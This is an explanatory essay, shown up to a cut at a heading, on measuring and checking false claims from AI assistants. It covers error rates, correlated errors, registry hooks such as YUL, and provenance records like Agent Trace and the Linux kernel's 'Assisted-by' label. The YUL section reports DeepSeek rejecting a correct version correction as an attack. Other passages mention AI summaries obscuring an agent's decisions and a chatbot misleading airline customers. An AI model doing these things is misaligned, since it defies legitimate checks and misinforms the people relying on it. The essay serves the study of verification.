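How often a model gets cloud configuration wrong depends heavily on what counts as an error. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) had each model write 510 files for Terraform, a tool that sets up servers and storage from a written description, in this case on Amazon's cloud. Terraform accepted 85.3 percent of GPT-5.4's files as valid and could work out a plan for 73.1 percent of those valid files. The corresponding figures were 80.4 and 88.5 percent for Claude Opus, and 78.6 and 75.6 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the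 planning failures came from variables without a value, which Terraform reports at once.

Security problems are less visible. Even with detailed security instructions, only 23.1 percent of Claude Opus's valid files passed the scanner Checkov, but 92.5 percent passed another scanner, Trivy. A file failed Checkov if it broke any rule, while the researchers set Trivy to ignore low-severity problems. The model's measured error rate therefore depends on which scanner is used and how strict it is.

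Many of these failures aren't false claims. In *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025), invented or misplaced settings were the second most frequent error in cloud templates, but made up only 6.44 percent of errors. In *IaC Generation with LLMs* (2025), Nekrasov, Fossati and colleagues raised a model's success on Terraform tasks from 27.1 to 62.6 percent by supplying structured reference material on the available settings.

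Legal claims have some of the highest error rates. Fan and colleagues checked individual legal statements against the sources that models cited for them, and failed a statement if any detail of the citation was wrong or the source supported it only in part. By this strict standard, 44.8 percent of Claude Opus 4.5's statements failed without web search and 33.0 percent failed with it. In *Expert Evaluation of LLM's Open-Ended Legal Reasoning on the Japanese Bar Exam* (2026), a law graduate checked the laws and precedents that o3, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus mentioned in their exam answers, and judged 66.9 percent of the mentions of precedents false, but only 14.8 percent of the mentions of laws.

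Neither study is a good guide to tax rules. A tax rate is probably more like a statute than a precedent, because an authority publishes it in one place. But that is a guess, and rates with many exceptions could be worse.

### Many claims in one system

Suppose a system depends on n independent claims, each false with probability p. The chance that all of them are true is (1 − p)^n, so the chance that at least one is false is:

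1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 25 claims independently has a 4 percent chance of being false, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one is false. With 17 claims, the chance is about 50 percent. A team that would accept each of the 25 claims on its own will therefore probably accept at least one false claim.

The formula can also convert an error rate per response into an error rate per call. If each response contains ten function calls and 25.7 percent of responses have at least one error, the error rate per call is about 3 percent, again assuming independence.

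When claims have different error rates, the chance that all of them are true is still the product of their individual chances. For example, if 20 package names each have a 4 percent chance of being false and five claims about outside services each have an assumed 20 percent chance, the chance of at least one false claim is 1 − 0.96^20 × 0.8^5, or about 86 percent. A perfect check of the package names would lower it to 67 percent, and one of the service claims would lower it to 56 percent. An hour is better spent on the service claims unless checking the names takes almost no time.

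Claims in one system are rarely independent. An assistant that misunderstands a payment provider will probably get several things about it wrong. If each of 25 claims has a 4 percent chance of being false, an average of one will be false whether or not the claims are related, but errors in related claims tend to occur together. Suppose the claims come in five groups of five, and each group is either entirely true or entirely false. The chance of any error drops from 64 to 18 percent, but a system with an error now has at least five false claims, compared with an average of 1.6 if the claims were independent.

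This makes a discovered error more informative. If the credit company's developer learns that the provider does repeat its notices, everything else the assistant said about that provider is worth rechecking. It also makes a second opinion less useful. In Fan and colleagues' research questions, 4 to 20 percent of the wrong references in a model's first answer reappeared later in the same conversation. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) took the prompts on which a small model kept suggesting suspicious packages and gave them to a larger model from the same family. The larger model also failed on about 84 percent of them. Those prompts were already hard, and some were traps, so the figure overstates the problem for ordinary questions.

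### What a check is worth

Let d be the share of errors that a check catches, and L the extra loss if an error surfaces later instead of now. Without a check, the expected extra loss is p × L. With the check, it is p × (1 − d) × L, plus the cost of checking. The check therefore pays for itself when:

cost < p × d × L

With p = 0.04 and d = 0.9, a check is worth up to $720 if L is $20,000, and up to $36 if L is $1,000. For a developer who costs $90 an hour, that justifies up to eight hours of checking in the first case and 24 minutes in the second.

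The value of d is easy to overestimate. The credit company's test sent only one notice, so it could not have caught a repeated one. For this claim d was therefore zero, and the test was worth nothing, whatever the loss. Miranda-Pena and colleagues found that tools that analyse code without running it caught between 14 and 85 percent of invented library features, depending on the tool, the model and the set of tasks.

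Looking up a package name catches every name that doesn't exist, but not a name that an attacker has already registered. About half of the names that Raj and Sahu's detector flagged were already on PyPI, so a lookup alone would have passed them. Some of those may be harmless, since the detector judged them by features such as the number of maintainers.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. If a check wrongly flags 5 percent of true claims, then at p = 0.04 it raises 4.8 false alarms for every 100 claims and catches 3.6 errors. When the tool Pyright checked programs by GPT-4 and Claude 3 on one of Miranda-Pena and colleagues' benchmarks, only about a third of the programs it flagged had an error. A team should count the time it spends on false alarms as part of the time spent checking.

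A second check is worth much less than the first. When a claim passes a check with d = 0.9, the chance that it is false falls from 4 percent to about 0.4 percent. Another independent check of the same quality is then worth about $75 at L = $20,000. If both checks rely on the same source, the second may be worth nothing.

### What makes a late discovery expensive

How easily an error can be undone often matters most. A wrong number in a draft takes a minute to change, but a company can't recall a payment or a disclosure so easily. In the study by Singla and colleagues, 36.8 percent of the agents' vulnerable choices needed a new major version of the package to fix them, compared with 12.9 percent of the people's. A major version can break the code that uses the package, so the agents' errors were harder to undo as well as more frequent.

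Every part of the system that relies on a wrong claim also has to be corrected, as the refund rules did at the credit company. The longer the correction is delayed, the more such parts can be added and the more damage the error can do.

When an error is obvious right away, the loss (L) is small, even if the error is embarrassing. Most invented package names fail at installation and waste a few minutes. Churilov's rates together imply that roughly one suggested package in 2,500 is both invented and registered by somebody within six months. Only some of those registrations are hostile, but a developer who installs a hostile package runs an attacker's code. Looking up a package takes so little time that even a small chance of this justifies it.

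Errors that cause no trouble at first can last for years. *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly* (2025) cites a finding that developers eventually replace only 22 percent of the deprecated functions in their code. They have little reason to look at an old function while it still runs.

### When nobody knows the numbers

People rarely know p or L. The published rates come from hard questions, older models or whole files, and L depends on what other people will build later. A team may also skip a sensible check because a result calculated from two guesses looks precise.

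But the decision often doesn't need precise numbers. Rearranging the rule gives a break-even probability, cost ÷ (d × L), above which the check is worthwhile. If a half-hour check costs $45, d is 0.9 and L is $20,000, the break-even probability is 0.25 percent. The measured rates for packages, functions and laws are well above that, so the team should check even if its estimate of p is several times too high. If L is $1,000, the break-even probability is 5 percent, and it's unclear whether to check, but a wrong choice loses little. If p is really 8 percent, skipping the check costs the team $27 on average.

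The prepaid-credit company could apply this to four of its nine claims. The amounts are illustrative, with d = 0.9 for every claim and ten minutes of a developer's time valued at €15. The loss for repeated notices assumes that customers have spent or withdrawn half of six months' false credit and that sorting out the rest takes €2,400 of staff time.

| Claim | How the error would surface | L | Cost of check | Break-even p |
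|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every message to this address comes from the provider | Somebody forges notices and spends the credit | €20,000 | €15 | 0.08% |
| The provider sends each notice once | Refunds and receipts don't match after six months | €6,000 | €15 | 0.3% |
| The amount is in euros | The first balance is a hundred times too high | €300 | €15 | 5.6% |
| The company may refund a small balance after a year without asking | A customer or regulator objects | €6,000 | €450 for a lawyer | 8.3% |

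The developer should check the first two claims under almost any assumption. The value of checking the legal claim depends more on the rate used, which varies by kind of claim. At 4 percent, the rate for package names, a lawyer's answer would be worth only €216, and the company would not pay for it. At 14.8 percent, the rate for laws in the Japanese study, the answer would be worth about €800.

A team can also adjust p for each question. It should be higher for a small provider than for a famous one, since Fan and colleagues found that models struggled with obscure facts. It should also be higher for anything that has changed recently, and probably lower if the assistant had the current documentation in its context.

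Expected loss is a poor guide when a single error could ruin the business. A 0.1 percent chance of losing €2 million has an expected loss of €2,000, but a company with €500,000 in the bank can't absorb a €2 million loss and should pay more than €2,000 to avoid the risk. It makes sense to require a check before deleting live data or making a large payment, whatever the expected loss.

L also changes after the decision. When the credit company's developer asked about repeated notices, the refund rules didn't exist, and a reasonable estimate of the loss might have covered little more than a few lines of code. The possible loss grew much larger when the accounts team began paying out balances, but nobody had a reason to reconsider the claim. A team that skips a check because little depends on the claim should therefore look at the claim again when something new depends on it.

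## Checking a claim before building on it

The share of errors a check catches depends on where it gets its information. If the credit company's developer asks the assistant again whether the provider sends each payment notice once, the answer comes from the same training and may repeat the same error. Observing what the provider's servers actually send gives the developer evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant. The table starts with the check that is least independent of the model.

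| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same model again | Guesses that change from one run to the next | Anything the model gets wrong consistently |
| Ask a different model | Errors peculiar to one model | Misconceptions that models share |
| Read the cited source | Invented sources and dropped conditions | A source that is itself wrong or out of date |
| Query an authoritative registry | Names that don't exist, old versions, changed rates | Whether the thing does what the assistant said |
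| Test the real system | Behaviour that the documentation leaves out or gets wrong | Rare conditions and later changes |

### Asking the same model again

Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing may answer differently when asked again, which is a useful warning. Getting the same answer again is weaker evidence that the claim is correct than it seems, because separate runs of a model have *correlated errors*, meaning they tend to fail on the same questions.

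Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, express this as a number of effective independent opinions. If N runs have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth:

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

If ρ is the correlation between runs' failures, N runs count as N opinions when they fail together no more often than chance would produce (ρ = 0), and as one when they always fail together (ρ = 1). The researchers gave four small models questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions, with one right and one wrong answer for each question. Runs of the same model had an average correlation of 0.679. Ten runs therefore count as 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4 opinions, and no number of runs can count as more than 1/ρ, or about 1.5. In a simulated prediction market where copies of one model bet on the answers,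 accuracy stayed between 66 and 70 percent whether there were five copies or 40. A single copy scored 70.2 percent.

For a yes-or-no question, the correlation ρ also gives the share of errors that a second run would expose. If each run is wrong with probability p, the second run contradicts a wrong first answer with probability (1 − p)(1 − ρ). At p = 0.04 and ρ = 0.679, that is about 31 percent. The share may well be higher for a current assistant, since these models were small and old, and questions about misconceptions probably raise the correlation. By the expected-loss rule, even 31 percent can justify a check that takes ten seconds. But a contradiction shows only that one of the answers is wrong, and the developer still has to find out which.

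Some of the correlation comes from the training that turns a language model into an assistant. In one model family, training on preferred answers raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80. In another test, making a model's choice of words more random lowered it from 0.85 to 0.54 and reduced accuracy only slightly. Even then, ten runs were equivalent to only 1.7 independent opinions.

A second question is more useful if it asks the opposite of the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 open models on pairs of claims of which exactly one was true, such as "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and the same sentence with "larger". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, and a reader can see this without knowing which is true. The credit company's developer could ask whether the provider sends each notice exactly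 once and then, in a new conversation, whether the provider ever sends a notice twice. Two yeses would reveal an error, but a yes followed by a no would not, because those answers are consistent even though both are false. After the researchers corrected for the models' habit of saying yes, such contradictions exposed between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that two models both accepted in their written answers.

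### Asking another model

Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so asking a second company's model is a weaker check than it seems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on the Helm leaderboard, the pair had picked the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Across 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. The random baseline is a little unfair because some wrong options are far more tempting than others, but tempting wrong answers are also the most likely to get into a developer's code.

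Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. If that trend has continued, today's best models may be worse at checking each other's claims than their accuracy suggests.

Later tests also found that models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate judges whose errors were independent would almost always have been right. Kohli treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable minority opinions. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) compares models that judged which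 of two answers was better. The errors of leading models from different companies had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini.

| Test | Opinions asked for | Average correlation | Effective opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues | Ten runs of one small model | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| Begin and colleagues | Ten different small models (calculated) | 0.40 | 2.2 |
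| Kohli | Nine models from seven developers | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Six leading models | 0.44 | 1.9 |

Human opinions seem to be more independent than those of AI models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. At a correlation of 0.2, ten people would count as 3.6 independent opinions. Forecasts are a different kind of claim from facts about software, but a colleague who has used the payment provider probably knows things that no model learned.

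The formula can still be too optimistic, because an average over pairs hides the questions that every model gets wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 330 maths problems, and all of them failed the same 17 (5.2 percent). The correlations between pairs had predicted about 2 percent. Every model also failed the same 7.9 percent of programming tasks. Models released since June would probably solve some of these. Chen counted a problem even if the models gave different wrong answers, so a developer who compared the models might have seen them disagree and become suspicious.

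Choosing a second model from another family helps less than people tend to assume. Gorbett and colleagues found that it lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of reading the models' judgments, the share rose slightly. (Both methods read the judgments from the models' internal activity rather than from their written answers.) The arithmetic explains the small effect. If two models each accept a false claim with probability p, both accept it with probability:

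p² + ρp(1 − p)

When each model's error rate p is 0.2, lowering the correlation ρ between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the chance that both are wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Keeping ρ at 0.36 and lowering p to 0.15 reduces it to 6.8 percent. Picking the most accurate second model available is therefore usually better than picking the most different one. Difference still helps when accuracy is equal. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) chose groups of five models by how differently they produce text. These groups' majority votes were wrong about a tenth less often than those of equally capable groups.

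### Reading the source

A reader can open the page an assistant cites and check whether it exists, whether it supports the claim, and whether the assistant left out a condition. This catches many errors. Fan and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.5's legal statements with the model's own citations, and a third failed even when the model had web search.

The correct answer is sometimes easy to find. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which a tribunal held the airline responsible for misleading information from its chatbot. The correct information was available elsewhere on the same website.

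A source can also be wrong or outdated, as Amazon's wiki was, so a reader should check who published it, when, and for which version of the product. Searching for the opposite of the claim also helps. An assistant that claims notices arrive once may cite a page that explains delivery but never mentions duplicates, while a search for "duplicate webhook" would turn up the warnings.

### Looking it up in a registry

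An official list can settle some claims, such as those about package names and tax rates. Such lists are especially good for exposing *stale claims*, which were once true but no longer are. A project's manifest is the file that lists the outside packages it uses. Coding agents produce many stale claims when they write version numbers into this file, because the numbers they remember date from their training.

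Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, describe a tool that looks the numbers up automatically. YUL runs as a hook, a program that the agent's software starts at a fixed point, whatever the model decides. When the agent tries to save a manifest, or to run an installation command that names a version, YUL first looks up each package in its registry. It blocks the change in three cases:

- the package doesn't exist
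- the agent asked for an exact version that is older than the newest stable release
- the agent gave a range of versions that excludes the newest one

The agent then receives a message with the correction, such as version 2.5.4 of the numpy package instead of 1.26.4, and has to try again. YUL checks each new attempt the same way. If a package doesn't exist, YUL can't suggest a version, so it returns an instruction to use a real package.

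To test it, the researchers prepared 60 short tasks, ten for each of six package systems. A typical task asked for a Python project that does heavy calculations with arrays, and no task mentioned a package. Two agents, Claude Code using the model Opus 5.5 and OpenCode using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did every task three times without YUL and three times with it, for a total of 720 runs. Among the runs without YUL in which the agent used the expected package, Opus chose a stale version in 42 of 146 (29 percent) and DeepSeek in 54 of 139 (39 percent).

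| Package system | Stale runs, Opus 5.5 | Stale runs, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Actions | 30 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Maven (Java) | 6 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Go | 3 of 30 | 3 of 23 |
| Cargo (Rust) | 3 of 26 | 2 of 25 |
| PyPI (Python) | 0 of 21 | 0 of 23 |
| npm (JavaScript) | 0 of 9 | 0 of 8 |

GitHub Actions runs automatic jobs, such as testing code after each change, and has no command that fetches the newest version of a component. Both agents typed versions from memory every time, for example version 4 of a common component that had reached 7.0.1. For Python and JavaScript packages, they mostly used installation commands that look up the newest release. The Maven results also fit this explanation, since Opus consulted the Java registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14. The overall rates depend heavily on the choice of tasks, and without GitHub Actions they would be 10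 percent for Opus and 22 percent for DeepSeek.

With YUL on, Opus again chose a stale version at first in 42 runs and DeepSeek in 54. After YUL's message, Opus switched to the newest release in 39 of those runs (93 percent) and DeepSeek in 52 (96 percent). Sharma and colleagues call this a guarantee, which is too strong a word for a tool that failed in five of 96 cases. In two of the five, the agent had declared the package in a part of the file that YUL doesn't read, and in one it had a compatibility reason for the older version.

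In the other two, DeepSeek rejected the correction. YUL had suggested releases newer than the model's training data, and DeepSeek took the message for an attack, reasoning in one run that "v7 doesn't exist". It expressed similar suspicions in 11 runs, though it eventually accepted the new version in most of them. In effect, it was checking the registry against what it had learned in training. Opus raised no such doubts, probably because the model is instructed in Claude Code to treat hook messages as if they came from the user. OpenCode passed on the same text as an error message without identifying its source.

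A lookup can also return outdated information. DeepSeek twice consulted a Maven search service whose outdated index listed an old release of the Spring Boot framework as the newest. An older version is sometimes the right choice, though. Both agents picked older releases of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, and always using the newest release would have broken it.

The newest version isn't necessarily the right one. The researchers counted a run as corrected if it ended on the newest release, whether or not the program worked. A new major version can break code that the model wrote from its memory of the old one. A release can also contain new bugs or malware, which is a reason to wait a few days before updating, and a tool that requires the newest release prevents that wait. A team could reasonably use the same kind of hook with a milder rule, such as allowing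 any supported version that has no known vulnerability and is at least a week old.

### Testing the real system

No registry lists how a payment provider behaves when a connection drops, so if the documentation is vague, the developer can test the claim that the provider won't resend a missed notice. Many providers offer a test environment, where the developer could send a test payment, withhold the confirmation, and wait to see whether the notice comes again. A second notice would show that the claim is false. Not receiving one is weaker evidence, since the test environment may not retry the way the live one does, or the retry may come the next day.

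Triggering the fault deliberately works much better than waiting for it. If one notice in 500 arrives twice, a developer who watches 100 live notices has an 82 percent chance of seeing no duplicate (0.998^100). Reducing that chance to 5 percent would take about 1,500 notices, or a little over two days of the credit company's traffic.

Some claims can't or shouldn't be tested by experiment. A company can't find out what a law permits by seeing whether anybody objects, and it shouldn't delete live data to learn whether the deletion can be undone.

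### Tests that repeat the assumption

The credit company's developer wrote a test based on the same false belief as the function. An assistant can do the same when it writes tests for its own code. These tests usually run against a mock, a program that imitates the outside service. An assistant that assumed the service sends one notice per payment will probably write a mock that sends only one.

Adding more tests of this kind doesn't help. Similarly, Tieman and Markou argue that AI reviewers add no real protection if they repeat the errors of the model they review. Their data concern answers to benchmark questions rather than tests, so it isn't clear how often this happens in practice. Tests written by the same assistant are still good at finding ordinary coding bugs.

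A developer can fix this by taking the test's inputs from the provider, recording real messages or copying the examples in its documentation. The developer can then repeat, delay or drop some of these messages, and a person or model that hasn't seen the code can work out the expected results from the documentation.

Sometimes it is easier to stop depending on a claim than to check it. For example, once the credit function checks for duplicates, nobody has to find out whether the provider repeats its notices.

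### What people do when researchers watch

Someone has to decide to use these checks. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, define overreliance as behaviour, such as accepting a wrong output, and distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. Underreliance is the opposite failure, such as ignoring a correct recommendation. People can distrust an answer and still use it when they are short of time, so studies that observed people are better evidence of reliance than studies that asked them.

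In *The Decision to Verify*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) gave 199 people six hard factual questions, each with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. For each person, about half of the answers were wrong. Participants had a web-search button and could use any other source, and a browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

Most participants checked either every answer or none. For all six questions, 82 opened ordinary web pages, while 63 never opened any. Links in the chatbot's answers accounted for only 1 percent of the ordinary pages participants visited, so hardly anyone was reading the cited sources. People who trusted chatbots checked less, but whether an answer was wrong made no measurable difference to how often people checked it.

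Participants in the experiment sometimes relied on chatbots too much and sometimes too little. Those who trusted chatbots did better when the chatbot was right and worse when it was wrong. Those who thought a question was too hard for the chatbot avoided more of its errors but also rejected more of its correct answers. A warmer tone, with emojis and compliments, made people agree more often with wrong answers.

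Visits to other AI tools went with higher accuracy, while visits to ordinary web pages did not. This seems to favour checking a claim with a second model over checking it against a source, but the link was clear only when the chatbot had been right. When it was wrong, any benefit from other AI tools was too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers had also written questions on which web sources conflict, which put ordinary search at a disadvantage.

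People probably check less at work than they did here, since these participants knew that a browser extension was recording them and had a search button in front of them. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's *AI fluency index* draws on nearly 10,000 real conversations with Claude from January 2026, of which 12.3 percent produced an artifact such as code or a document. When a conversation produced an artifact, users were more likely to explain their goal (by 14.7 percentage points), but less likely to check facts (by 3.7 points) or to question the model's reasoning (by 3.1 points). Less checking is worrying here because other people go on to use the artifacts. The real difference may be smaller, though, since a user who runs the code or reads the documentation in another window leaves no trace in the conversation.

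### What people say they do

In *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026) analysed 506 accounts by scientists who program, nearly all of them in the United States. In a summer 2025 survey, each scientist described a recent task and how they had judged the AI's output.

| How they judged the output | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Ran the code | 52.8% |
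| Inspected its output | 22.5% |
| Read the code | 19.4% |
| Checked documentation or another reference | 8.9% |
| Compared it with a known result | 7.5% |
| Used a test suite | 2.8% |
| Asked a colleague | 2.0% |
| Compared it with another AI tool | 0.4% |

These shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted only what people explicitly wrote, and someone who mentioned running the code may have read it too. The ranking is more informative. Running the code tests whether it works on the data at hand, but it would not have tested a claim about somebody else's service, such as the one behind the credit function. Checking a reference might have, but fewer than one in ten scientists mentioned doing so. The scientists' confidence in their evaluation was not reliably related to the methods they reported. It was more closely related to how much they trusted the tool and themselves.

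Latif, Raihan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 116 professional developers in Bangladesh for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe*. They also watched 14 developers build an application and interviewed each of them afterwards. In the survey, 93.1 percent agreed that an AI had solved a problem for them that they could not later explain. All but one had at some point accepted code that turned out to contain a subtle bug. Most developers could say the same of code by colleagues, and the question didn't measure how often it happens. Developers who read carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Careful reading may be the reason, or careful readers may differ in other ways.

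The two surveys can't be compared directly, because the scientists described a single task while the developers described their general experience. Neither survey shows how many false claims the reported checks would have caught.

### Getting people to check more

A general warning is the easiest measure and has the weakest support. In their review of experiments, Blanchard and colleagues describe a study by Kıyak and colleagues in which the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" didn't change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to the source made people more sceptical of AI in general but no less influenced by the particular falsehoods they saw.

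Measures that make checking easier, or show people what to check, work better. Blanchard and colleagues found that links to sources and visible contradictions reduced reliance on wrong answers. Explanations alone could increase reliance on both right and wrong answers, perhaps because they make an answer feel complete without making it easier to test. Cabrera and colleagues found that telling people where a system tended to fail helped them spot its errors in all three kinds of task studied. A software team could apply this by keeping a short list of risky claims, such as version numbers, retry behaviour and tax rules, instead of reminding people to be careful.

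Having people work on a problem before they see the AI's answer can also help. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which people who did this relied less on wrong answers, but the work took more effort. The developers in Latif and colleagues' study likewise said that checking used up much of the time the AI had saved them. A team that demands this effort for every claim loses much of the benefit of using an assistant, and people who are tired of checking may start to approve claims without checking them.

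It therefore makes sense to automate the check for any claim a registry can settle, and to save people's attention for claims that need judgment or an experiment. YUL's check runs whether or not the developer is in the habit of checking. No similar check exists for whether a payment provider repeats its notices, so a team has to name someone to check claims like that before others build on them.

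## Recording where a claim came from

The result of checking a claim is easy to lose. Suppose the credit company's developer learns that the provider does repeat its notices, and adds a check for duplicates to the function. A year later, a colleague who sees no reason for those lines may delete them. If the developer decides that the claim isn't worth checking, nobody else will know the developer considered it. A provenance record can prevent both problems, but only if it contains what the next person needs.

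### What a later reader needs to know

| The record should contain | Why a later reader needs it |
|---|---|
| The claim's exact wording | A word like "normally" can change what the claim means |
| Who or what stated it | Other claims from the same model or person may share the error |
| The source behind it | The source may have changed, or may never have supported the claim |
| The date | An old claim may have gone stale |
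| Whether and how anyone checked it | An unchecked claim looks just like a checked one |
| What depends on it | Somebody has to correct those things if the claim is false |

A summary is a poor substitute for the exact wording. *Bridging the Gap on AI-Assisted Scientific Software Development Through Transparency and Traceability* (2026) describes a project that links readable logs of its agent sessions to the code. AI-written summaries of these logs shortened or obscured some of the agent's decisions. The project also follows a quality standard, NQA-1, which requires someone other than the originator to verify the work. That is a good reason to record who did a check as well as how.

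One participant in *Choose Your Own Adventure* (2026), a study of programming with AI, asked for a tool that would show which sections of the code were AI-generated and which prompts produced them. The participants disagreed about whether seeing a colleague's AI conversations would change how they review code.

### Agent Trace

Most software projects keep their code in a version-control system such as Git, which stores each saved change as a *commit* with an author, a date and a message. Git's "blame" command shows which commit last changed a line, but not whether a person or a model wrote the change. *Agent Trace* (2026), an open specification from the company behind the Cursor code editor, defines a format for recording this. Version 0.1.0 appeared in January. In April, the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) advised teams that use coding agents to assess tools that implement it, and named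 Cline, OpenCode and Git AI as early supporters.

| Field | What it holds | Weakness as a record of a claim |
|---|---|---|
| Contributor type | "Human", "ai", "mixed" or "unknown" | "Mixed" covers both AI code that a person edited and a person's code that an AI edited |
| Model | The provider, name and version of the model | Optional |
| Line ranges | The first and last line of each stretch of code | A missing check has no lines |
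| Content hash | A short code computed from the text of a range | Changing the text changes the hash |
| Conversation link | The web address of the conversation that produced the code | Optional, and the conversation may be private or deleted |
| Timestamp | When the tool recorded the trace | Doesn't show how old the model's information was |

To find out where a line came from, a reader uses blame to find the commit that last changed it, then looks in the trace record for that commit and file for the range containing the line. The line numbers refer to the file as it stood at that commit, but the format doesn't require a record to name the commit. In the specification's example of a minimal valid record, the only information about origin is that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file. If somebody inserts a line above them, those numbers become wrong, and the record contains nothing to help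 correct them. The example is also invalid under the specification's own rules, which allow a version number such as "0.1" but not "0.1.0".

Cursor explicitly lists quality assessment as a non-goal, so the format has no field for whether a claim is true or whether anyone has checked it. One example includes a "confidence" of 0.95 in a section for additional data, but the specification doesn't define the field. A reader could easily mistake a 95 percent chance that AI wrote the lines for a 95 percent chance that they work. A team could add its own fields for claims and checks to the same section, but other tools wouldn't be able to interpret them.

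The larger gap is that the record can leave out an assistant's advice. If the credit company's developer reads the assistant's answer in a browser and types the function by hand, the correct contributor type is "human", which the specification uses for code that a human developer wrote directly. The record would be accurate but wouldn't show that the assistant was involved. Amazon says the one AI-related incident in its March outages began with a person acting on a tool's advice.

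### Git AI

Git AI, an open-source tool that is now part of OpenAI, creates records of this kind automatically. Each time an agent edits a file, a hook compares the file with its previous state and marks the new lines as AI-written. If a person changes lines between agent runs, it marks those as human-written. When the developer commits the work, the tool gathers these marks into a Git note, which adds data to a commit without changing it. The note lists which lines came from each agent session, along with the model, the person in charge and a link to the full session.

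The link to the session is the most useful part of the note for someone tracing a claim, because the session may contain the question, the answer and any source the agent read. But the session is stored outside the project's Git history, on the developer's computer or on a server, so a reader two years later may find the note but not the session.

The tool avoids some hard disputes because it doesn't try to detect AI-written code by its style. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes one such dispute, in which the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a contribution of 8,770 added lines as probably AI-generated. The contributor said AI had only helped with autocompletion, and the available evidence couldn't settle the matter.

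### The Linux kernel's label

A label in the commit message is much simpler. Linux kernel developers introduced one in 2026 and dropped it within months. The original rule, which It's FOSS reports shipped with Linux 7.0 in April, asked contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line naming the AI tool and model version.

In July, the kernel developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping the rule. He objected that not everyone followed it, that it gave AI companies free advertising, and that nobody had made clear why the project wanted the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior maintainer, disagreed because he used the label to know when to review a patch as AI-assisted. He didn't care whether the name on it was real. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants*, noted that at least one maintainer was removing the labels before applying patches.

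The developers first shortened the label to "Assisted-by: LLM", as an intermediate version of the Linux kernel documentation shows. This removed the advertising, but also the detail that would help someone find other patches from a model with a known weakness. In the discussion that Corbet started, Konstantin Ryabitsev suggested adding what the model had done, such as "design, codegen, tests". That would have made claims easier to find, since a model that helped with the design probably supplied some of the beliefs behind it.

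On 8 October, the maintainers decided at a meeting in Prague to drop the requirement, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026). Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reports that about 10 percent of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to that point carried the label, though developers believed AI use was much more common. Many contributors didn't know about the rule, and others left the label out on purpose. The number of missing labels is unknown because nobody knows what share of commits were AI-assisted.

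Maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a blog post that quotes the news site LWN, reports that this information should now go into the cover letter, the introductory email to a set of patches. That helps the reviewer but not someone who reads the code's history two years later. The post's author complains that it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced a defect. Kubernetes, another large open-source project, similarly requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids "assisted-by" lines, according to a message in the July kernel discussion.

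One of the remaining kernel rules is more useful for claims than the label was. The current Linux kernel documentation requires an AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug to state explicitly if it couldn't build or test the fix, or couldn't reproduce the bug. A reviewer can act on that statement without knowing which model was involved.

A commit message can also hold more than a label. *Lore* (2026) proposes using it for a structured record of each decision and the knowledge behind it. It notes that AI-generated commit messages describe what changed in the code, which a reader can already see, but leave out why. The proposed records would be permanent, which suits decisions better than claims. If a claim turns out to be false, the old message will still present it as true, and the correction has to go into a later commit that the reader may never open.

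### Bills of materials, signed records and content credentials

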